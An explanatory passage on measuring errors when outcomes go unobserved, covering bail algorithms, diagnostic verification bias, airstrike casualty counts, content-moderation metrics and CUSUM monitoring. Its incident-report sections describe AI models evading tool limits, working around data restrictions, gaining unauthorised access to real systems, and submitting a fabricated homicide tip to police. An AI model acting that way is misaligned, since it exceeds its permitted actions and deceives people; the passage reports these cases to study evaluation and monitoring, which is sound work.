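Lakkaraju and colleagues use this variation in a method called contraction. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge 700, of whom 120 miss their court dates. The evaluator then does the following:

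1. Rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the program's estimate of their risk.
2. Jail the riskiest 200 on paper, which leaves 700 released, as many as the strict judge released.
3. Count how many of these 700 missed their court dates. The records show this, because the lenient judge really did release them all.

If the count is 90, the program did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. But the evaluator has tested the program only as a second filter after the lenient judge, who had already jailed 100 people. The program alone might have released some of them, with unknown results. Contraction also cannot test a policy of releasing more than 90% of defendants, because no judge did that.

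*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to bail decisions in New York City. In its simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without raising crime. Any policy that jails fewer people has to release some whom the judges jailed, so the second figure depends on estimated outcomes for those people. The random assignment of cases makes the estimates more credible, but the outcomes remain unobserved.

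### Patients nobody checks

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. It arises when a patient's initial test result affects whether they get a definitive test. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

Suppose 10,000 patients take a test and 100 of them are ill. The test flags 80 of the ill patients and 99 of the healthy ones. Doctors check every flagged patient, and a random 5% of the others:

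| | Ill | Healthy | Patients checked | Illnesses found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 | 179 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 | 491 | 1 |

The doctors know of 81 ill patients, and the test flagged 80 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 80/81, or 98.8%, when it is actually 80%. Its specificity, by contrast, appears lower than it is. The doctors have confirmed that 589 patients are healthy, and the test left 490 of them unflagged, which gives 83.2% instead of the true 99.0%.

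The positive predictive value, 80/179 or 44.7%, is correct because the doctors checked every flagged patient. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values stay unbiased when the decision to check depends only on the test result. The values can become biased if doctors also consider other information about the patient.

The Begg and Greenes correction uses weights, as importance sampling does. One in 20 unflagged patients was checked, so the single illness found among them counts as 20, and the corrected sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%.

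That answer rests on one patient. Each of the 20 missed patients had a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the doctors could easily have found none of them, or two:

| Illnesses found among the 491 | Chance of this result | Corrected sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 80% |
| 2 | 19% | 67% |
| 3 | 6% | 57% |

The correction is right on average, but more than a third of the time it would put the test's sensitivity at 100%. Even when the doctors find exactly one illness, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 99%. To find ten of the missed cases, they would have to check about half of the unflagged patients.

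The estimate also depends on which patients are in the 5%. Suppose doctors check the unflagged patients who look worst, rather than a random sample, and find eight of the 20 missed cases. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimate of 160 missed cases and a sensitivity of 33%. An analyst could correct for this if the doctors had recorded what made a patient look unwell and had checked at least some patients of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the records contain everything the experts knew. If doctors never check a certain kind of patient, the analyst has no results from such patients to weight more heavily.

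### Alarms that prevent what they predict

An alarm can also change the outcome that evaluators use to judge it. Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 200 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. The staff respond quickly and prevent 60 of those cases. The records then show 40 cases of sepsis among 200 flagged patients, so the alarm seems to have a positive predictive value of 20% instead of 50%. At a hospital where everybody ignored the same alarm, its measured value would be 50%.

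If developers train the next version on these records, it may learn that such patients rarely get sepsis and stop flagging them.

Evaluators can also make the opposite error. If they count anyone who receives antibiotics and blood tests as having sepsis, a false alarm that prompts a doctor to order both will look correct.

A hospital can avoid both errors before deployment by running the program silently, so that it calculates scores but shows them to nobody. Staff still treat the patients they recognise as ill, so the hospital can compare against outcomes under ordinary care, unaffected by the alarm, but not against outcomes without any care. Silent running harms no one as long as nobody yet has good reason to think the alarm would help. Once the alarm is on, the hospital loses this comparison unless it keeps withholding some alerts.

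### Counting civilians killed by airstrikes

An airstrike can make it hard to find out who was killed. It may kill the people who knew who lived in the building, and investigators may be unable to reach the site because the enemy holds the area. If the crew thought the people inside were fighters, the military may record the dead as fighters. Missed targets can also stay hidden, because a commander who decides against a strike may never learn whether the building was an enemy headquarters.

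In September 2015 the American-led coalition against Islamic State bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing four members of the Razzo family. It then posted a video in which it described the houses as a car bomb factory. Khan and Gopal (2017) later obtained part of the military's inquiry for *The Uncounted*, their New York Times investigation. Analysts had watched 95 minutes of drone footage and seen no weapons, but also no women or children outdoors. They took the absence of women and children as a sign of a headquarters, although women in the city rarely went out under Islamic State. An equipment error had since destroyed the footage. The coalition had judged the report of civilian deaths credible within six weeks, but left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year because of what a spokesman called "an administrative oversight".

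Most of the civilian deaths the coalition acknowledged were reported by its own crews and analysts, who looked for civilians in video of the strike. When outsiders reported deaths, staff tried to match the report to a log of strikes, then reviewed footage and other records. They didn't routinely send anyone to the site, citing access and security. Such a review often misses what the original decision missed, because someone who mistakes a family for fighters before a strike can make the same mistake when watching the video afterwards.

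Khan and Gopal instead chose three areas of northern Iraq that Iraqi forces had recently retaken: the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites they could identify as hit from the air under Islamic State rule, whether or not anyone had reported a death there. At each site they interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after. They also checked each reported death with local officials.

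The Iraqi air force had bombed the same areas, so they asked the coalition to compare their coordinates with its log. Coalition analysts classed a site as a probable coalition strike only if it lay within 50 metres of a logged strike.

| Sites included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
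| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | about 20% | 75 |

The total of 75 comes from *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), an interview with the two journalists by Airwars, a London group that monitors reports of civilian deaths. According to the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or one in 157, had killed civilians. The survey's rate was 31 times as high.

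The choice of 50 metres affects how many strikes count as the coalition's. The log was also unreliable. The nearest logged strike to Qaiyara's water plant was 600 metres away, but the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. An official who relied on the log would have dismissed a report of deaths there.

The factor of 31 rests on six deadly strikes out of 30, which gives a 95% interval for the rate of about 8% to 39%. Even 8% is 12 times the official rate. But this interval accounts only for chance, and the three areas were not a random sample of Iraq. The official rate covers every strike in the country, including any on isolated positions with no civilians nearby, so part of the gap may reflect where the bombs fell. The survey also left out western Mosul, where some of the worst bombing took place, and the families of Islamic State members, who had fled or were in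 camps. These omissions probably lowered its rate.

Comparing records for the same places gives stronger evidence. Khan told Airwars that 21 people died at sites within 50 metres of six strikes the coalition had logged, and that the coalition had acknowledged none of those deaths. An evaluator who judged targeting software against the official record would have scored all six strikes as free of civilian harm.

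The laws of war allow some unintended civilian deaths, so a civilian death isn't always a targeting error. Khan and Gopal found an Islamic State target close by in about a third of the deadly strikes. They found none in about half, which suggests poor or outdated intelligence.

### The military's response and later changes

Before the survey appeared, the coalition's former commander, Stephen Townsend, had argued that outside estimates were vastly inflated because critics relied on scant information and couldn't make the detailed assessments the coalition did. The coalition did have footage and intelligence that outsiders lacked. Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that establishing the truth would take "a combination of both" views, from the air and from the ground.

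Three weeks after publication, the coalition had not commented publicly on the survey. That December it reported insufficient evidence that a strike on another part of Mosul had harmed civilians. *US-led Coalition in Iraq’s Lame Boast on Civilian Death Inquiries* (2017) reports that Human Rights Watch had documented 13 deaths there and offered the victims' names and a witness's contact details. A spokesperson replied that the coalition had considered "all reasonably available evidence" and did not take up the offer.

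In *Response to The New York Times' "Civilian Casualty Files"*, Renner, a US Air War College professor writing in his own name, raised a statistical objection by comparing the 103 sites with the more than 118,000 munitions that coalition aircraft had used by the end of 2019. The objection is weak because a sample's precision depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on its share of the total. A sample of 30 strikes is enough to tell a rate of 20% from one of 0.6%. One strike can also use several munitions. The choice of only three areas is a better reason for caution.

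The official count later rose, and by 2019 the coalition accepted that it had killed at least 1,302 civilians in 34,502 strikes, according to Common Dreams (2019). Even if every death had come from a separate strike, that would be one deadly strike in 26, still far below the survey's one in five. American law has required an annual report on civilian casualties since 2018. These reports can also overcount. The Intercept (2021) found that in one of them the military wrongly accepted responsibility for 50 deaths, most of which allied aircraft had caused.

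In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm. ProPublica traces the plan partly to the 2021 Kabul drone strike and partly to a New York Times investigation. The Pentagon has since cut the programme back. In May 2026 the department's inspector general found that it no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet its legal duties, according to a letter from members of Congress including Crow and Warren (2026). *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Part of the programme may return, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

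The Pentagon counted 153 civilians killed by U.S. military operations in 2025, a figure that leaves out deaths from strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). If future counts fall while fewer people investigate, the counts alone won't show whether strikes have become safer.

### Who appeals

A platform that removes a post usually keeps a copy, so the evidence survives. The bias comes from relying on user complaints to find errors. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly. If 40% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, the platform restores 160 of the 500 posts. Another 995 users appeal against correct removals and lose.

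The platform could then publish two misleading figures. Restored posts make up 0.16% of all removals, about a third of the true error rate of 0.5%. They also make up 13% of all appeals, about 27 times the true rate.

Comparing platforms by their number of successful appeals is no more reliable. Suppose a second platform wrongly removes 2,000 posts but makes appealing so tedious that only 5% of the affected users try. If appeals succeed at the same rate as on the first platform, it will restore 80 posts. It makes four times as many mistakes as the first platform but has half as many successful appeals.

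The people who appeal also differ from those who don't. A shop owner who has lost their main source of customers will try harder than a teenager whose joke was removed, and some users can't read the appeal form or don't expect anyone to listen. Basim Razzo, who survived the strike on his house in Mosul, spoke fluent English, had relatives at American universities and could point to the coalition's own video. It still took him 15 months to get the coalition to confirm that it had bombed his home. A survivor without these advantages would probably have gone uncounted, and so would the journalist threatened on Instagram if she had known nobody at Meta.

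Successful appeals can reveal what kinds of mistakes a system makes. To find out how often it makes them, the platform has to draw removed posts at random and have reviewers judge them again without seeing the first decision. Even this review can't show whether a banned user would have threatened someone, because the ban may have prevented it.

### Ways to fill the gap

Random follow-up requires the weakest assumptions, which are that the evaluators reach nearly everyone they select and that their check is accurate. Whether it is ethical depends on what the check involves. A hospital can telephone a random sample of the patients it sent home, or look for their names in death records, without putting anyone at risk. But a court would have to release a random sample of defendants whom judges consider dangerous, and a platform would have to leave up a random sample of threats. Investigators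 could visit a random sample of airstrike sites, though often only after the fighting has moved on.

When it would be wrong to change decisions at random, evaluators can compare decision-makers who already differ in strictness. This exposes nobody to a new risk, but it requires cases to reach judges or doctors as if by chance. The results are also harder to interpret if the decision-makers differ in skill as well. A doctor who sends many patients home and sees few of them deteriorate may be lenient, or may be very good at recognising who is ill.

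Researchers sometimes go further and extrapolate. Suppose that among defendants released by judges who release 60% of their cases, 10% miss their court dates. For judges who release 70%, the figure is 12%, and for those who release 80%, it is 14%. Extending a straight line through these points gives 18% if judges released everyone. This is the missing base rate only if the trend stays linear above 80%. The defendants whom every judge jails may be much riskier than the trend implies, and there are no data on how they would behave if released.

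Bounds avoid such assumptions by covering every possible value for the missing outcomes. In the verification example, 9,330 unflagged patients went unchecked. The test's sensitivity was 98.8% if none of them was ill and 0.9% if all of them were. This range is too wide to be useful because the unchecked patients far outnumber the known cases, as they usually will when the condition is rare.

Bounds work better when few outcomes are missing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a formula based on age and criminal history recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. In 195 of the 943 hearings where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the judge required no deposit but the formula recommended cash bail, so those people's behavior after release could be observed. In another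 89, the judge required cash but the formula recommended release without a deposit, and it is unknown how those people would have behaved without the cash requirement.

The formula was right about the 89 if all of them would have behaved well, and the judge was right if none would have. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a range 19 percentage points wide. Even a range that wide can show which made more mistakes. If fewer than 53 of the other 195 people caused trouble, the formula made more mistakes than the judge even if it was right about all 89. Ben-Michael and colleagues used narrower bounds, which also drew on hearings where the judge saw the recommendation, and found that the formula alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime.

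They had chosen at random which hearings came with the recommendation. The judge made every decision, so no defendant's freedom depended on an untested program acting alone. This design also gives the exact effect of the advice on the error rate, even though the error rate itself stays unknown. Let F be the share of all defendants who are released and then cause trouble, J the share who are jailed, and B the unknown share who would cause trouble if released. The jailed defendants include B − F who would have caused trouble, so J − (B − F) were jailed unnecessarily. Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

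total error rate = F + J − (B − F) = 2F + J − B

Random assignment makes B the same on average with and without the advice, so it cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other. Suppose advice lowers F from 12% to 11% and raises J from 25% to 26%. The total error rate falls by one percentage point, whatever B is. (In Dane County, where J stands for cash bail, the advice made no significant difference.) The calculation counts both mistakes equally, but an evaluator can weight them differently. It requires that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might change how they behave.

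A hospital could test an alarm the same way, by showing it for a random half of patients. This is easiest to defend while doctors don't know whether the alarm helps. It also deals with the treatment effect, because the hospital compares the two groups' outcomes instead of scoring each alarm. But rare harms again require a very large sample. If 0.12% of patients sent home die within a week, as Obermeyer and colleagues found, and an alarm could prevent a quarter of those deaths, the hospital would need about 180,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

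## Measuring errors after deployment

Few hospitals could enrol 180,000 patients in each arm of a trial. Users of a large social media platform publish 180,000 posts in under a minute, but a person or a model still has to judge each post the company wants to learn from. The company therefore has to measure rare errors with only as many judgements as it can afford.

### Harmful content that stays up

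To estimate how much rule-breaking content a platform has missed, staff take a random sample of views, label the content in each, and calculate the share of views that showed rule-breaking content. Meta calls this share prevalence. It is the base rate when each view counts as one case, so a threat that a million people saw counts a million times as much as one that a single person saw.

The cost depends on how many violations turn up. With n labels and a prevalence of p, a sample contains about n × p violations. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and as a share of the estimate it is

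relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 violations. If 0.05% of views break the rule, staff must label about 100 / 0.0005 = 200,000 views to find that many. At 30 seconds per label, this is about 1,700 hours of work for one rule in one period. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. Even with 200,000 labels in each of two quarters, a change of less than about 28% could easily be due to chance.

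Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10% to 0.11% at the end of 2025. If 0.07% to 0.08% is a 95% interval, simple random sampling would need about 1.2 million labels to produce one that narrow. Violent and graphic content rose over the same period, from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta credits the fall in nudity to language models it deployed to close gaps in enforcement, and attributes the rise in violent content to world events.

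A change in prevalence doesn't by itself show whether the system got better or worse. Suppose that without moderation, 1,000 of every million views would be of posts that break a rule, and the system prevents half of them, leaving 500. A war then brings more violent footage and doubles the 1,000 to 2,000, but the system now prevents 70% of them, leaving 600. Prevalence has risen by a fifth even though the system has improved. To calculate the system's sensitivity, the platform would need to know how many views the removed posts would have had, which it can't observe.

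Measured prevalence can also change when labellers are trained or organised differently. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the figure for nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025 because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes a similar rise in the figure for violent content on Facebook after labellers received better training.

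In March 2026, Meta announced that its next figures would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. Those figures showed less nudity on Facebook, but part of that fall could come from the new way of measuring. Meta could check by having the old and new labellers judge the same views.

### Using scores to choose the sample

Platforms can reduce the number of labels by using a classifier, a program that scores how likely each post is to break a rule. Staff label a larger share of the views with high scores, then weight each group's violation rate by its share of all views. Pinterest also uses machine learning to choose which posts to label. Here is an invented example with the same overall prevalence of 0.05%:

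| Classifier score | Share of views | Labels | Violations expected | Violation rate | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 0.1% | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 0.03% |
| Middle | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 98.9% | 45,000 | 4.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

These 52,000 labels give the same 10% relative standard error as 200,000 labels on random views. The weights are also more trustworthy than in the importance sampling examples, where evaluators had to estimate how common risky cases were, because a platform can score every view and count how many fall in each group.

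Nearly nine in ten labels still go to the low-score group, where staff will find only four or five violations. The labels are useful there because the group contains almost all the views, so a small change in its violation rate has a large effect on the total.

If nothing changed, leaving out the low-score group would lower the estimate only from 0.05% to 0.04%. But suppose drug sellers adopt a new code that the classifier doesn't recognise, and their posts attract another 0.05% of views. The true prevalence doubles to 0.10%, while the high and middle groups look the same as before. A random sample of 45,000 low-score views would now contain about 27 violations instead of four or five, an increase that staff would almost certainly notice.

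### Permitted content that comes down

Wrongful removals are much easier to measure, because staff can draw a random sample of the posts the platform removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines precision as the share of content the company acted on that really broke its rules. This is the positive predictive value of its enforcement. Two people may label each sampled item, with a third to settle disagreements.

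At the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about 9% of actions on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were mistakes. Estimating an error rate of 9% with a relative standard error of 10% takes only about 1,000 labels.

Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in a quarter. This is compatible with an error rate of 9% of removals, since Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the share of content it removed at under 1%. For every 100 billion items posted, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals.

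| Figure | How it is calculated | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Views of rule-breaking content / all views | 0.07% to 0.08% (nudity on Facebook) |
| Precision | Correct actions on content / all actions on content | About 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram |
| Wrongful removals | Items wrongly removed / all items posted | Under 0.1% (late 2025) |

A platform can also report the number of mistakes, which falls if it removes fewer posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since the start of that year, when it began to allow more speech. Suppose a platform used to remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and now removes 250, 25 of them wrongly. It makes 75% fewer mistakes, which benefits users, but each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. The platform may also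 be missing more harmful posts.

All these figures measure decisions against Meta's rules. The rules forbid some lawful content, including much adult nudity, so Meta can count the removal of a lawful post as correct. Someone who wants to know how much lawful speech a platform removes would have to relabel the same sample by a legal standard, which varies by country.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms have to break these down by official EU language. Meta's precision figure combines decisions by automated systems and human reviewers and averages them over the whole world, so it can't replace these indicators.

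The Act's text doesn't specify how to calculate an error rate, so figures from two platforms may not be comparable. If a platform counts only the removals it later reversed as errors, its error rate depends on who appeals. Meta's reports under the Act give the number of account restrictions by reason and country, but not how many were mistakes.

### The mistaken bans of 2025

During 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that more than 500 of them contacted the broadcaster. Some had lost photographs or customers, and some feared the police would come.

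One of them, a former teacher in London, lost his Instagram account in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologised for its mistake. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience.

Meta acknowledged in June that it had banned some Facebook Groups in error, but denied there was a wider problem with accounts. It often reversed bans that the BBC raised, without commenting on the cases. In July it announced "aggressive action" against abuse, including the removal of 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. Even if 95% of those removals were correct, about 32,000 would be wrong.

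Meta also widened its rules that month so that it could disable accounts for liking or saving child abuse content, according to *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* (Schneider, 2025). That change may have affected some later bans, but it can't explain those from May.

Meta's reversals show that at least some of the accusations were false, but the complaints don't show how many bans were wrong. Some people who complained may have broken the rules, and journalists raise the cases they find most convincing.

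Meta announced the 75% fall in American mistakes on 27 August 2025, in a report covering the spring quarter, when many of these bans took place. Both the announcement and the complaints could be accurate. If a platform makes 50 million mistakes in a quarter and wrongful bans for child exploitation then rise from 5,000 to 50,000, the extra bans add less than 0.1% to the total. A false accusation of child abuse and a wrongly deleted comment each count as one mistake, so the total can fall while the worst mistakes become ten times as common.

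The definition of precision that Meta introduced later that year covers actions on content and doesn't mention bans. A separate audit of bans would not cost much. Staff could draw 300 accounts at random from those banned under the child exploitation rule, and reviewers could examine each one without knowing the outcome of any earlier review. If 30 of the bans were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 7% to 14%.

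In 2026 the Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its first case about an account ban. Many came from people who denied ever posting anything related to child exploitation. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board called on platforms to publish how many accounts they ban for a single violation, and under which rule. These counts could have revealed a sudden rise in bans for child exploitation, though not whether the bans were mistaken. The Board also argued that an appeal is ineffective if it puts the same information through the same automated process.

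*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people had signed a petition for explanations and human review by July 2026. A Meta spokesman replied that the company's new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times had asked about.

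### Silent trials and staged release

A company can test a claim like this on live traffic by having the new system record what it would do while the existing system continues to make the decisions. Hospitals can test an alarm the same way by running it silently. An air defence unit could also run a silent trial, in which its computer records which passing friendly aircraft it would classify as missiles, with no launcher connected.

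Suppose both moderation systems process the same million posts. Both remove 900 of them. The old system alone removes another 100, of which 60 break the rules and 40 don't. The new system alone would remove another 150, of which 120 break the rules and 30 don't. The new system therefore catches 60 more violations and makes ten fewer wrongful removals. Reviewers need to label only the 250 posts on which the systems disagree, because the others don't affect the difference. But since reviewers don't label the posts on which the systems agree, the comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that both systems make.

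A system can also improve on average while getting worse on some posts. Suppose a new system makes 20% fewer mistakes on nine-tenths of posts but 50% more on the remaining tenth, which are in less common languages. If the old mistake rate was the same everywhere, total mistakes fall by 13%, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87. Nobody outside Meta knows whether its own 13% reduction includes an increase like this, but employees' accounts give reason to ask. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews in which employees told the Guardian that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Meta rejects the description of its moderation as broken.

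A silent system also affects no one, so the trial can't show how people will respond to it. Spammers, for example, don't reword their posts to get past a filter that hasn't blocked them. With a software agent, the record stops being informative after the first action the agent proposes but doesn't take.

After a silent trial, a company can release the new system in stages, starting with perhaps 1% of accounts. Suppose the system wrongly bans one account in 10,000 each month, and the company takes a month to discover this. On a platform with 100 million accounts, a full release would produce 10,000 wrongful bans in that month, and a 1% release would produce 100. This protection works only if each stage lasts at least as long as it usually takes to discover mistakes.

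The company should choose the first accounts at random. The other 99% then form a comparison group. An election or a war would affect both groups, so the company won't mistake its effects for those of the new system. Starting with one small country would lose this advantage. Either way, a small stage can't rule out very rare harms.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes the company's transition as phased, with testing at each step. It reports that in detecting adult sexual solicitation, AI caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and reduced the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* that by June 2026 language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of all review requests, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Even after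 the last phase, a company could keep a small random share of cases under the old process to continue comparing the two.

### Raising the alarm when errors increase

Once a system is in full use, staff can keep checking a random sample of its decisions. They need a rule for deciding when a few extra errors are more than bad luck. An ordinary significance test run every day would eventually give a false alarm even if nothing had changed.

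The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Ewan Page introduced in 1954, is designed for repeated checking. The evaluator chooses an acceptable error rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that the test should detect. A running score S starts at zero and changes after every checked case:

S after the case = max(0, S before the case + w)

Here w is ln(p₁ / p₀) if the decision was an error, and ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)) if it was correct. The test raises an alarm when the score S reaches a threshold h. Errors raise the score and correct decisions slowly lower it. Since the score can't fall below zero, a long good record doesn't delay the alarm when the system gets worse.

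Suppose the acceptable rate is one error in 10,000 cases, and the evaluator wants to detect a doubling of that rate. Each error adds 0.693 to the score, and each correct decision subtracts 0.0001. With a threshold of 4, six errors within about 1,500 cases would trigger the alarm.

If the error rate hasn't changed, this test gives a false alarm about once in 2.1 million checked cases. If the rate doubles, the alarm comes after about 84,000 checked cases on average, by which time staff have seen about 17 errors. At 1,000 checks a day, that takes 12 weeks. If the system makes 10 million decisions a day, the doubling adds 1,000 errors a day, or about 84,000 extra errors before the alarm.

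The same test would detect a larger change sooner. If the error rate rose tenfold, detection would take about 7,000 checked cases, or a week. Lowering the threshold to 3 would let the test detect a doubling of the error rate after about 59,000 cases instead of 84,000, but false alarms would come three times as often.

Wrongful removals are again easier to monitor. If 9% of removals are mistakes, a similar test would detect a doubling after fewer than 100 checked removals on average. But a test on all removals could miss a surge in wrongful bans for child exploitation, so the most serious actions need their own tests. Running more tests also produces more false alarms. If each of 100 tests gives a false alarm every 5.7 years, staff will have to investigate one about every three weeks.

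Factors other than the system can also trigger an alarm, such as stricter training for reviewers or a single viral post that appears in the sample many times. Pan and colleagues caution that successive records from a deployed system often depend on one another, which undermines methods that treat them as interchangeable.

Frequent checks reveal problems that quarterly averages hide. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. If false positives doubled for three days, the quarterly total would rise by only about 3%.

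Some harm happens too fast for any such test. On 17 October 2026, Meta's automated systems wrongly suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action. Organisers told reporters that the account was down for about 90 minutes. That month Meta told Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. A two-hour limit would have been too slow for No Kings. When an hour matters, a platform has to check individual decisions before they take effect.

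### What incident reports can show

Random samples rarely contain the rarest failures, which usually become known when someone reports them. An incident report can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. Makers of medical devices are legally required to collect such reports.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact.

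Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" on a Philadelphia police tip form, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It then claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

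Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The incident exposed this gap in the list of forbidden actions, and one case is enough to justify closing it.

An evaluator can't estimate how often models make a given error from incident reports alone. The evaluator also needs the exposure, such as the number of tasks in which the model reached a form it could submit. Without such figures, Pan and colleagues recommend using incident reports only to classify causes. They suggest that incident registries also publish how much people use each system, measured for example in hours of work or tool calls.

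Counting reports doesn't show how many errors occurred, because one report can cover any number of them. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025) records thousands of mistaken bans as one incident, and the AI Incident Database's *Locked out of Instagram?* (2025) also files the lockouts under one. A chart of incidents per year would give the thousands of bans the same weight as one false police tip.

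The stated cause of an incident may also change. Meta first attributed the No Kings suspension to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it blamed a security system that had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts.

### Errors that take months to find

The false tip was dated 18 July 2026. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam and had not passed it to investigators, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

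Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August because the search had missed a set of transcripts that included it.

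Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, while the first three in 141,000 is a rate of one in 47,000. To estimate the chance that a model will break into a real system when a test accidentally gives it internet access, evaluators would need to divide by the number of hacking exercises with an accidental connection. Both rates instead divide by transcripts, many of which came from work in which such a break-in could not have happened.

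Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones. A search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search. Checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would help little with events this rare. If a sample of 3,000 contained no incidents, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 470,000 transcripts with incidents among the 472 million that the first scan didn't flag. A better test would be to plant invented incidents of various kinds and count how many the search finds.

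Delays in discovery also make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose a company knows of four incidents from the last quarter, and in earlier years it had found only 40% of each quarter's incidents by the same point. The best estimate for the quarter is 4 / 0.4 = 10 incidents. This correction assumes that the company finds incidents as quickly as it used to. If it has just begun searching much harder, as Anthropic did in 2026, it may already have found most of them, and the estimate of ten will be too high.

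Incidents can also fall because models have fewer chances to cause them. After the cases in its October report, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. While access is off, models in those evaluations cannot send false police tips, so the absence of tips is not evidence that the models have improved.

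## Testing the human reviewer together with the system

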